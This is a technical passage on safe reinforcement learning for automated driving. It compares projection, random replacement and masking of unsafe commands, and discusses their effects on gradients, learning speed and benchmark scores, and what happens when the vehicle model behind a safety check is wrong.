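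The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes per task used to train the network. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a limit. The layer also predicts only one step ahead. The researchers allowed for inertia by setting the limits slightly inside the real walls, but a car at 20 m/s needs a much larger margin, so a designer would have to use a signal that already includes the stopping distance. Krasowski and colleagues class the method as probabilistic because the learned network can be wrong.

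A more recent design also learns its correction from experience but has a formal certificate. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the parameters of the optimisation problem without a model of the system. They report better safety and smaller corrections than with a conventional model-based filter.

### How correction distorts exploration

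In the previous section, the following car's policy was a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and about 86% of its draws were forbidden. Projection replaces each forbidden draw with exactly 0.92 m/s², so the car explores the rest of the permitted range in only about 14% of cases.

Commands on the boundary also tend to leave a smaller permitted range at the next step. If the car executes 0.92 and the lead car holds its speed, the next range ends at −0.13, so the car has to brake. If it executes 0.15 instead, the next range extends to 0.75. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few forbidden proposals in a row quickly shrank the permitted set, and they suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary.

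Random replacement spreads the same 86% of commands evenly over the permitted range. The car then brakes harder than 3 m/s² about 37% of the time, which the policy would almost never do. This method explores widely, but it makes little use of what the agent has learned, and the braking would alarm the driver behind. The car would brake fully in 86% of cases if the fallback were the substitute.

### Many proposals, one outcome

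Suppose the policy outputs a single command instead of a distribution, as in TD3. In this state it outputs 2 m/s², but the best acceleration is −1 m/s². Algorithms like TD3 improve the policy by following the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the command. Projection can remove that gradient in two ways.

If the algorithm treats the correction as part of the environment, it learns the value of each proposed command. Proposals of 2, 1.5 and 0.92 all lead to the same executed command and reward, so $Q$ is flat between them and the agent gets no signal to propose a smaller command.

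If the algorithm treats the correction as part of the policy, it learns the value of executed commands only, and the slope of $Q$ at 0.92 correctly points towards braking. But to adjust the network's weights, the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection, which multiplies that slope by the rate at which the executed command changes with the proposal. This rate is zero for proposals above 0.92, so they produce no adjustment.

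Lin, Hung and colleagues (*Escaping from Zero Gradient*, 2021) identified this second version as the zero-gradient problem. They expect it to be worst early in training, when proposals are often far outside the permitted set. When the policy outputs several commands, the gradient loses only the component perpendicular to the boundary. In the earlier example, the safety layer corrects a proposal of 0.9 throttle and 0.8 steering to the same command as a proposal of 0.8 and 0.6, but shifting the proposal parallel to the boundary would still change the corrected command. Where two limits meet in a corner, the agent can lose the gradient in both directions.

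A policy that samples its actions from a distribution is less affected by this problem. When the mean is 2, 14% of the following car's samples are permitted, and the agent can learn from them that braking does better, but almost none are permitted when the mean is 5.

The problem affects how the agent learns, but it doesn't lower the best performance the agent can reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained behind a correction performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the same correction stays in place after training. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when a command would make it impossible to guarantee safety later on. Checks used in traffic also forbid many safe commands, so the best policy behind such a check may be worse. The theorem also doesn't cover how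 long training takes.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared the two treatments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a point navigating around obstacles. They prove that both produce identical updates for A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. For TD3, treating the correction as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, and several runs that differentiated through the projection never converged. Their explanation is that $Q$ is completely flat only if the network estimates it perfectly, so errors in the estimate can leave a usable slope, whereas the zero in the projection's derivative is exact and affects every update.

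### Restoring a slope

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty, usually $w\|a - a'\|^2$, from the reward whenever an action is corrected. The penalty is $1.17w$ for a proposal of 2 and shrinks as the proposal approaches 0.92, so the agent again has a reason to propose less. Because the penalty enters the value estimate, the agent also learns to avoid states where it will need corrections later. But large values of $w$ made TD3 much worse in the pendulum task.

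An algorithm that differentiates through the projection can't recover the lost slope from the reward. It can instead add the squared distance to the policy's training objective, which pulls proposals as far as the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second value network to predict future penalties for each proposal. This network can move the policy into the interior, and it did better than the distance term on three of the four tasks. The exception was navigation, where the best path runs close to the obstacles, so the best actions are often on the boundary. For each TD3 task, at least one of these two versions matched or beat the penalised agent that treated the correction as part of the environment. Both versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

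Lin and colleagues avoid the projection's derivative altogether with a method based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which searches for improvements only inside the permitted set:

1. Project the proposal to get a permitted command $a'$, here 0.92.
2. Find the slope of $Q$ at $a'$. Here it favours braking.
3. Find the permitted command $v$ that lies furthest in that direction, here −6.
4. Move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way there, to $a' + \alpha(v - a')$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives 0.57.
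5. Train the policy to output something closer to that target.

The policy's output moves from 2 towards 0.57 even though it started in the flat region. The method requires a convex permitted set.

On a simulated running robot with a power limit, the Frank-Wolfe method reached an average return of 6,513. The same base algorithm scored 2,747 with plain projection, 3,065 with a penalty and 1,399 when it differentiated through the projection. SAC with projection scored 4,874. After the Frank-Wolfe updates, 3% of proposed actions broke the limit, compared with more than 75% for SAC and PPO. The results are averages over five training runs, and none of the tasks involved driving.

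A mapping that sends different proposed actions to different safe actions, such as the ray mask, can replace projection. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two and notes that projection can leave training stuck indefinitely.

### Four ways to record a corrected command

After a correction, the program has the command the policy chose, the command the vehicle executed, and the outcome of the executed command. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of storing this data for learning. Here $r$ is the reward that followed the executed command and $p$ is a penalty.

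| What the program records | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | 2 | $r$ |
| Proposed command with a penalty | 2 | $r - p$ |
| Executed command | 0.92 | $r$ |
| Both | 2, and separately 0.92 | $r - p$, and $r$ |

Recording the proposed command keeps the data consistent with the policy that produced it, as PPO requires, but causes the flat region in $Q$. If the executed command is recorded instead, the outcome is credited to the right action, but PPO trains on commands its policy did not choose. When random replacement has turned 2 into −6, the recorded command is eight standard deviations from the policy's mean, and that one record can produce a very large update. Projection changes commands less, so the problem should be smaller.

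SAC, TD3 and deep Q-learning can learn from commands that another policy chose, so training them on the executed command causes fewer problems. But a value network trained only on permitted commands has no data about forbidden ones. Lin and colleagues found that some of their comparison agents learned slowly because they used the slope of $Q$ at forbidden proposals, where the network had never been trained.

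### The benchmark of 2023

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking with five algorithms: TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning, and PPO with either continuous commands or commands chosen from a fixed list. They trained each combination ten times on two tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor hovering in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. Every method used the same precomputed set of safe states, so the comparison doesn't depend on the quality of the safety check.

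No restricted agent ever left the safe set. On the pendulum, nearly all of them ended up with similar scores. The quadrotor separated them more clearly. These are average rewards in tests after training on the proposed command without a penalty, and values closer to zero are better:

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous commands | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
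| PPO, list of commands | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Deep Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Replacement was best on average, but not for every algorithm, and several of the differences in score were smaller than the variation between tests. Without restrictions, SAC, TD3 and continuous PPO scored between −0.86 and −0.90 and were outside the safety limits about 95% of the time. Unrestricted PPO choosing from a list of commands scored −0.11 and stayed safe in these tests.

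Agents trained with replacement also needed fewer corrections. After training, the program corrected 52% of SAC's commands with projection and 5% with random replacement. A likely reason is that a random substitute usually does worse than a well-chosen command, so the agent benefits from proposing permitted ones. With projection, the agent loses little by proposing a forbidden command. The racing agent that learned to request full throttle in corners relied on its correction in the same way.

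With both replacement and projection, penalizing each correction gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, averaged over the algorithms. A constant penalty was enough. For continuous PPO with replacement, the penalty raised the score from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of corrected commands from 23% to 10%. When the same agent learned from the executed command instead, it scored −0.43 and 86% of its commands were corrected. TD3 with replacement did slightly better with the executed command (−0.18) than with the proposed one (−0.19). Overall, recording the executed command, or both the proposed and executed commands, helped projection and harmed replacement.

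The 2023 mask for continuous commands was much cruder than the masks in the later study by Stolz and colleagues, which may explain why masking did poorly in 2023 but usually did as well as random replacement or better in the later study. The 2023 mask allowed only boxes with the same centre as the full command range, whereas the later masks could move and change shape with the permitted set. For the following car, the full range of −6 to 3 m/s² has its centre at −1.5, so the largest such interval within the permitted range is −3.92 to 0.92, which excludes the car's hardest braking. If the car had to brake at 2 m/s² or harder, no centred interval would be permitted at all.

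This doesn't explain the whole difference. A mask on a list of commands has no centre, yet masked PPO and masked deep Q-learning also scored worse than the versions that used replacement. These masked agents' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.16, so the benchmark is only weak evidence against masking a list.

Krasowski and colleagues found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous commands. They generally advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, because small numerical errors can leave the projection's optimisation problem without a solution. A program that uses projection therefore needs a fallback.

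### Optimisation-based correction on vehicles

Many vehicle designs fall under that exception. One is Wang's motorway agent, which used barrier functions. Like the agents in the benchmark, it did better in simulation with a penalty for corrections. Krasowski and colleagues also mention a comparison on adaptive cruise control in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

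A predictive safety filter corrects a command by planning beyond it. It searches for a whole sequence of commands that keeps the vehicle within its limits and starts as close as possible to the proposal, then executes only the first one. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, applied this to a simulated car that drifts along a curved path with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. The agent proposes how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's friction. The filter then chooses a sequence of curvatures $\kappa_0, \kappa_1, \dots$ that minimises

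$$\|\kappa_0 - \kappa_{\text{RL}}\|^2_{W} + \sum_i \|\Delta\kappa_i\|^2_{R},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{RL}}$ is the agent's proposal, $\Delta\kappa_i$ is the change from one curvature to the next, and $W$ and $R$ are weights. The sequence must keep the car on the track and within what it can physically do. Because of the second term, the filter can shift even a permitted proposal slightly to make the plan smoother. A conventional controller turns the result into steering and drive force.

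The researchers report smaller tracking errors and less computation than with a conventional predictive planner, but they compared it with the learned planner and the filter together. Their agent uses DDPG, which outputs a single command, as its successor TD3 does, and the agent's reward doesn't penalize corrections. The flat region in $Q$ could therefore affect this agent too.

An optimiser can also use the agent's output as a starting point without trying to stay close to it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) addresses a weakness of fast predictive controllers on motorways. These controllers simplify the problem around an initial trajectory and find only the best solution nearby, so a controller that starts from a plan to stay behind a lorry may never find the plan to overtake it. In SRMPC, a learned policy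 supplies a different initial trajectory, and the controller can depart from it.

In a simulated motorway scenario, combining the policy with the controller was safer and performed better than using either alone. The combination doesn't enforce a hard restriction, however, because the controller may relax its collision limits, with a penalty, when it can't find a solution that satisfies them, and the policy learned safety through a Lagrangian penalty.

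## What restriction does to learning difficulty and speed

Restricting an agent's commands speeds up learning because the agent has fewer commands to compare and fewer of its drives end in an early failure. But the restriction may also exclude the best command, which limits how well the agent can ever drive. A restricted agent can therefore drive better than an unrestricted one early in training but worse by the end.

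### Fewer commands to compare

The clearest theory covers agents that keep a separate value estimate for every pair of a state and a command. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many trial steps are enough to estimate all these values to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $N$ pairs, the number is of the order of

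$$\frac{N \log(N/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the number of commands in every state halves $N$, so it slightly more than halves the bound.

Suppose a car has 100 possible states and 22 commands (11 steering angles, each with two throttle settings). That makes 2,200 state-command pairs, and cutting the steering angles to five leaves 1,000. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) contains an earlier version of the proof with explicit constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls from about 7.9 trillion steps to 3.4 trillion. Such a small problem wouldn't take trillions of steps to learn, so the ratio of 2.3 is more useful than either bound.

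Azar and colleagues also presented a matching lower bound, which would mean that no method can do substantially better. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in that proof and give a new one for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. The number of samples these learners need still grows with the number of pairs in the same way.

This result is only a rough guide for a driving agent that uses a neural network. Such an agent doesn't learn each steering angle separately, so removing every other angle may save very little training. The proof also assumes a simulator that can start in any state and try any command there, but a car has to drive to a state before it can learn about it.

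Finding any reward can be the hardest part of learning. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes the worst case, in which only one sequence of $T$ commands earns any reward. With $A$ commands to choose from, an agent may have to try about half of all $A^T$ sequences. Over ten decisions, cutting the number of available commands from 22 to 10 reduces the number of sequences by a factor of about 2,700.

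Most tasks are much easier to learn than the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables for 155 deterministic game tasks and found that earlier bounds poorly predicted whether deep reinforcement learning would succeed. A better predictor was whether an agent could find the best command at each step by assuming that it would choose all later commands at random. This was true of 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved within five million steps, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't solve. The number of commands may therefore matter less than what happens when an agent chooses among them at random.

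### Fewer drives cut short

Suppose a drive ends as soon as the agent sends an unacceptable command, and 60% of random commands are acceptable at each step. The chance of 20 acceptable commands in a row is

$$0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 4 in 100,000. At ten commands a second, 20 steps last only two seconds. The average drive ends after 2.5 steps, so a million training steps contain about 400,000 drives, and only about 15 of them get past step 20. The agent has almost no chance to learn an overtaking manoeuvre that takes longer than that.

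A restriction that raises the share of acceptable commands to 99% lets 82% of drives get past step 20, and one that excludes every unacceptable command lets all of them do so.

The example exaggerates the problem. A single bad steering command rarely ends a drive, and the outcomes of successive commands aren't independent, because a car close to a wall has fewer acceptable options. The agent also improves without restriction. Even in the example, 12% of its drives get past step 20 once 90% of its commands are acceptable. The restriction therefore helps most at the start of training and in tasks where the reward comes only after a long run of adequate driving.

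Early failures also make good commands harder to recognise. If random driving ends in a crash within a few steps whatever the agent does first, a good first command earns hardly more reward than a bad one. Preventing those crashes gives the difference time to appear in the reward. This may make the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues identified hold more often, though they didn't test restrictions on commands.

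Short drives also waste computation. Simulators often run many copies of a scene in lockstep, and *FAST* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that one copy ending early can force the whole batch to restart. To avoid this, they continue the ended drive artificially and leave the extra data out of the learning update. A restriction that prevents early failures should also reduce this waste.

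### When the restriction excludes the best command

A car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase needs a steering angle of about 22.6 degrees to follow a bend with a radius of 6.5 metres. If the designer caps the angle at 20 degrees, the tightest circle the car can drive has a radius of 7.4 metres, so the agent will run wide in that bend however long it trains.

In general, an unrestricted agent could also follow any policy that the restriction permits, so the best restricted return can't exceed the best unrestricted one. The size of the loss depends on how good the remaining commands are. Suppose that in every state, some permitted command has an optimal value within $\eta$ of the best command's. Then

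$$V^*(s) - V^*_{\text{perm}}(s) \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible return from state $s$ and $V^*_{\text{perm}}$ is the best return with permitted commands only. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.1 at every step can add up to 10.

Excluding a rarely needed command has little effect on the average return. If full braking prevents a crash with a reward of −20 on one drive in a thousand, excluding it lowers the average return by only 0.02 per drive. A designer wouldn't notice this drop on the training curve, although the restricted car now crashes on a drive where it could have braked in time.

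Excluding commands that the vehicle can't execute doesn't reduce what it can do on the road, but comfort limits like those of Rothenhäusler and colleagues also exclude manoeuvres that the car could perform.

### Masks and removed buttons in games

Games allow a cleaner test than traffic because their rules determine exactly which commands are valid. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. Each command specifies a map square, and usually only two squares contain a unit the agent can use, so a random choice is much less likely to be valid on larger maps.

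One study compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid command, and trained each agent four times for 500,000 steps. The table gives the share of training that passed before an agent solved the task.

| Map | Random choice of unit is valid | With mask | Mask missing from the update | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 11.1% | 14.0% | Never |
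| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 11.5% | 30.6% | Never |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 18.4% | 49.1% | Never |

The masked agent took only about twice as long to solve the largest map as the smallest, although the largest has 36 times as many squares. On maps of 10 × 10 and larger, no penalised agent averaged a return above 1, compared with 40 for the masked agents. The heaviest penalty produced the worst results overall. On the three smaller maps, agents trained with it learned to avoid invalid commands almost completely but also harvested almost nothing, much like a driving agent that learns to stay parked.

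Agents in the fourth column drew their commands from the masked distribution but updated the policy with the unmasked probabilities. Most still learned, but on the largest map they took more than two and a half times as long as agents with the correct update.

Unmasked agents learn slowly partly because a network uses the same weights in many states. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show that when a command does badly in a state where it is invalid, the update also makes it less likely in states the agent hasn't reached yet, where it may be essential. In a dungeon game with 43 commands, unmasked agents' probability of descending an available staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. Masked agents kept it at roughly 50% or higher.

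On a simpler corridor task, the unmasked agent needed 84% of its training to reach a return of 1, while the masked agent needed 63%. These are averages over four runs that varied by 11 to 12 points. With a different network, the figures were 29% and 16%. A car could have the same difficulty with sharp steering, which is wrong on a motorway but necessary in a car park. Zabounidis and colleagues tested only games, so this is a conjecture.

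A mask saves training time partly because the agent doesn't have to learn which commands are valid. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to between 17 and 34. In the dungeon game, it fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues had more success when they added a network output that learned to predict which commands were valid. Using these predictions instead of the true mask, the agent scored 43.2, about the same as an agent trained without a mask (43.9).

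A penalty is a poor way to teach validity because it mixes a fixed rule with noisy rewards. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies agents that must discover the mask themselves. It assumes that each attempt reveals an exact validity score, a weighted sum of $d$ known features. An agent that avoids every command it can already infer is invalid then makes at most $d$ mistakes. If the designer supplies the mask, the agent makes none and faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer commands.

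Removing valid commands has less consistent effects. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it in several video games:

- In *StarCraft II*, masking unavailable commands and then removing unnecessary ones helped in two of four small tasks and made no difference in the other two.
- In *Obstacle Tower*, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly. During random exploration, steps backwards cancel steps forwards.
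- In *Doom*, agents with more buttons did better in the harder scenarios.
- In six Atari games, the choice of buttons made no clear difference on average. In the racing game *Enduro*, though, agents with all 18 joystick and button combinations beat those with only the nine that the game needs.

The *Enduro* result is odd because the extra combinations add nothing new. They may have helped by changing how often random play produced each effect.

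### Nine ways to steer in CARLA

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests nine sets of steering commands in the driving simulator CARLA. PPO agents trained for 4 million steps on four sections of one route through a small town. They observed top-down images of the road and measurements such as speed and distance from the lane centre. Each command set the steering to a value from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right) and the throttle to 0 or 0.2. The agents had no brake.

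| Steering commands | Steering outputs | Available at one step | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, −0.5 to 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 1,884,160 |
| Full set, −1 to 1 | 21 | 21 | Not reported |
| Fixed: −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Fixed: −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Fixed: −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 1,409,024 |
| Dynamic mask, −0.5 to 0.5 | 11 | Up to 5 | 2,752,512 |
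| Dynamic mask, −1 to 1 | 21 | Up to 5 | Not reported |
| Relative, −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 | Up to 5 | 1,024,000 |
| Relative, −1 to 1 | 5 | Up to 5 | 1,662,976 |

The dynamic mask permits only steering angles within 0.2 of the current angle. With relative steering, the agent chooses a change of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Both rules prevent the sudden swings that the full set of angles allows.

The target is 0.6 times the highest average reward that any of the nine agents reached during training. An agent's score is the first step at which its average reward reaches that target. This score measures early progress, and an agent can reach the target once and still never drive well.

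The relative agent with the narrower range reached the target in 46% fewer steps than the agent with the full set, while the dynamically masked agent needed 46% more. The difference probably comes from how the outputs represent steering angles. A relative output such as "slightly further left" is available almost everywhere, so the agent practices it often. Under the dynamic mask, the agent can choose an outer angle only when the wheels are already close to it, so it learns about that angle slowly. The number of options can't explain the difference, because near the middle of the range both rules permit exactly the same angles.

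Chance could also account for some of the difference. The study does not report how many training seeds it used, so each figure may come from a single run.

The two sets with three angles did poorly in training, as did the wider full set and the wider dynamic mask. A car limited to 0.1 can't turn sharply, and one limited to −0.2, 0 and 0.2 can't make small corrections. The other five agents drove 11 test routes, with five episodes on each. The last column below shows the total number of successful episodes.

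| Steering commands | Several turns (2 routes) | One turn (4 routes) | Straight (4 routes) | Whole training route | Successes out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 100% | 80% | 43 |
| Full set, −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 35 |
| Fixed, five angles | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 35 |
| Dynamic mask, −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 35 |
| Relative, −1 to 1 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20 |

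The relative agent with the narrower range had the most successes and the fastest start. The full set, the five fixed angles and the dynamic mask tied at 35 successes, although they needed very different amounts of training to reach the target. The masked agent stayed closest to the lane centre on the one-turn and straight routes, and tied with the full set on the training route.

These percentages come from very few distinct tests. The agents always chose their most probable command, so the five episodes on each route were probably nearly identical. With only four one-turn routes, a single route can account for a 25-point gap.

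The target can be misleading. The relative agent with the wider range reached it sooner than the full-set agent but had by far the fewest successes. On straight routes, it had the highest average reward of the five agents, 25,996, but reached the goal only 40% of the time. The agent receives reward at every step for staying near the lane centre and keeping a reasonable speed, so a long drive can accumulate more reward than a quick arrival.

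### When restriction speeds learning and when it slows it

Restriction helps most when a large share of the possible commands is useless or ends the drive, and the agent starts by choosing at random. The strategy game is an extreme case. Gains in driving have been smaller. For example, De Cooman and colleagues' motorway agents learned roughly four times as fast.

The gain can disappear if the restriction makes the outputs harder to learn from, as the dynamic mask in CARLA may have done. A very cautious check can also remove the gain. For example, if it keeps the car waiting at a junction, the agent collects plenty of safe experience but gets little practice at crossing.

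The check also takes time, so training took longer in the lane-changing study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff even though the agents needed fewer steps. In a simulator, a check that cuts the number of steps to a third saves time only if each step takes less than three times as long. A real car drives in real time, so fewer steps always save time as long as the check finishes before the next command is due. At ten commands a second, the 1.02 million steps of the fastest CARLA agent would take 28 hours of driving, compared with 52 hours for the full set.

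In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) deliberately trained a parallel-parking agent without an action mask, because a mask would have sped up convergence and hidden weaknesses in the reward. That makes sense when the reward is the subject of the experiment, but a designer who intends to keep the mask on the car has little reason to train without it. Tuning a reward also takes a lot of work. Özkaya and Gauger found that single training runs with standard settings consistently failed, so they had to search for reward weights and learning settings together.

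Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary commands and adding others once the agent can learn. Finer steering angles or looser comfort limits would be suitable later additions. A car rarely uses some necessary commands, such as full braking, so a designer can't identify the necessary ones by counting how often a trained agent chooses them.

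## When the model behind the restriction is wrong

A safety check uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so its guarantee covers the real car only as far as the model includes what the car and other road users actually do. Krasowski and colleagues allow the model to be much simpler than the real system but require it to be conformant, meaning that it must include everything the real system might do. If the tyres grip less than the model assumes, the brakes respond later or a sensor misses a cyclist, the check can approve a command that leads to a crash.

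### Less grip than the model assumes

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the lead car may brake at 8 m/s². With no reaction delay, the follower needs a gap of

$$g = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_f} - \frac{1}{b_l}\right),$$

where $b_f$ is the braking that the follower can guarantee and $b_l$ is the hardest braking of the lead car. If the follower can guarantee 6 m/s², the gap is 8.3 metres. On a wet road where it can guarantee only 4 m/s², the gap is 25 metres. Losing a third of the braking triples the gap, because the gap is the difference between two stopping distances and only one of them has grown.

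A program that still assumes 6 m/s² would let the follower drive 8.3 metres behind the lead car. If the lead car then brakes fully, the follower hits it after about two seconds, with a speed difference of about 8 m/s (29 km/h). The error shows up before the collision. After half a second of full braking, the gap is 7.8 metres but the check now requires 11, so no command passes. By then the follower is already carrying out its fallback manoeuvre and has no better one to switch to.

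The designer can assume braking of 4 m/s² at all times, which means keeping 25 metres on dry roads too. The car can also estimate grip as it drives, but it can measure the tyres' limit only when they are close to it, so gentle driving in the rain gives little information. A gap of 12.5 metres is enough if water reduces both cars' braking by a third, but the lead car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch, so a cautious check still assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s².

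### Late brakes and inaccurate sensors

Delays and measurement errors also increase the gap that the follower needs:

| What the check allows for | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Only the original assumptions | 8.3 m |
| Errors of 0.5 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in each speed | 11.8 m |
| Brakes that respond 0.2 s late | 12.3 m |
| Braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 25.0 m |
| All three | 33.4 m |

At 20 m/s, 33.4 metres is a headway of 1.7 seconds. That is close to the two seconds many driving instructors teach, though other drivers may pull into the gap.

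In ordinary driving, a delay often causes swerving, because the controller keeps correcting an error before its last correction has taken effect. The remedy is to include the delay in the model. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, modelled a small racing car together with its built-in speed controller, so that the model's speed approaches the commanded speed gradually. They also explain how to allow for the time the safety check takes. The program reserves a fixed computing time, predicts every state the car could reach by the end of it, and starts the check from that set. If the computation overruns, the car continues with its last verified plan or carries out a fallback manoeuvre.

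The same technique handles sensor error. The check considers every state that fits the measurement and passes a command only if it is safe in all of them. Random errors are fairly easy to notice because the readings jump about. A sensor that always overestimates the gap by a metre is more dangerous because its readings look normal.

### Road users outside the prediction

If the sensors miss a road user, the check treats the space as empty. When the sensors later detect the road user, the verified safe set shrinks suddenly, and the car brakes late and hard or finds no safe command.

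Kochdumper and colleagues' racing car treats everything that reflects its laser as an obstacle, so it doesn't have to recognise objects. But the laser can't detect a person behind a parked van. To account for hidden areas, the designer can design the check as if something were standing just out of sight, which limits the car's speed. With 15 metres of clear road visible, the car can stop in time from 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) when braking at 6 m/s², but only from 11.0 m/s (39 km/h) at 4 m/s². The limit is lower still if a pedestrian could step out closer than that.

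Drivers can also do something that the prediction rules out. In their traffic tests, Kochdumper and colleagues predicted all the positions that other vehicles could reach while obeying the traffic rules, so a driver who jumps a red light is outside the prediction. The fallback manoeuvre may then fail too, because the program verified it against the same prediction. A wider prediction would cover more drivers, but a car that has to allow for everything may hardly move, as happened at the junctions in Aachen. After a violation, the program can only drop the broken assumption and choose the least dangerous command left.

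### Fitting the model to the car

Conformance checking uses recorded drives to find out how wrong the model can be:

1. Engineers drive the car and record the commands and the measured motion.
2. They add an unknown disturbance to the model's equations and an unknown error to its measurements, each within adjustable bounds.
3. For each recording, a program computes every motion that the model allows under the recorded commands.
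4. It looks for small bounds that still place every recorded measurement inside the predicted range.

For the racing car, this gave a disturbance in the turning rate between −0.0104 and 0.0132 radians per second. Over the two-second planning horizon, the heading could drift by up to 1.5 degrees. At the car's top speed of 0.5 m/s, that moves it sideways by only 1.3 centimetres. At 20 m/s, the same disturbance would move a car 53 centimetres sideways, which is more than half the space on each side of a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane.

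The check has to enlarge every obstacle by the accumulated uncertainty. In the traffic tests, Kochdumper and colleagues limited this enlargement by verifying each plan together with a controller that continually steers the car back towards its planned path.

Engineers can use recordings to disprove a model but not to prove it correct, because the next measurement may fall outside bounds that covered all the earlier ones. Drives on a dry floor, for example, don't show how the vehicle will behave on a wet one. Krasowski and colleagues consider probabilistic methods more suitable when engineers can't put firm bounds on the model's errors.

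In *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021) measured how much caution can reduce a vehicle's chance of reaching its target. They trained a policy on a simplified vehicle model, then used it to drive a simulated vehicle whose dynamics they didn't know. The policy contains a term that pushes the vehicle away from a limit as it gets close. With obstacles placed directly in its way, the vehicle collided in 23% of tests and reached its target in 77%. When the program also predicted the risk several steps ahead, the vehicle never collided, but it reached its target in only 59.5% of tests. With randomly placed obstacles, the drop was much smaller, from about 97% of targets reached without the prediction to 94.5% with it.

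In Kochdumper and colleagues' 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the safety check prevented all ten of the original agent's collisions, and the share of goals reached rose from 95.35% to 96.25%. However, the agent was already safe in 99.5% of scenarios, so there was little to correct. The method by itself guarantees safety only for its planning horizon, which was 0.8 seconds here, while a car at 20 m/s needs 3.3 seconds to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If the scenarios are a random sample, zero collisions in 2,000 is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%.

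### Restrictions learned from data

When engineers have no reliable model, a program can learn the restriction from recorded motion. An ordinary barrier function gives the safety margin of a state, so the program still needs a model to work out which state a command leads to. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, train a network $B(s,a)$ that scores the command directly. The program permits a command if its score is zero or below. As with a model-based check, every permitted command must lead to a safe state that has a permitted command of its own. A trained network follows this rule only approximately, so the guarantee rests on two further conditions. First, the designer must already have either a controller that is safe from some set of starting states, such as an emergency braking rule, or a valid ordinary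 barrier function. Second, the learning error must stay below a known bound $\varepsilon$ throughout the relevant states. With a safe controller, the designer then tightens every limit by

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\beta},$$

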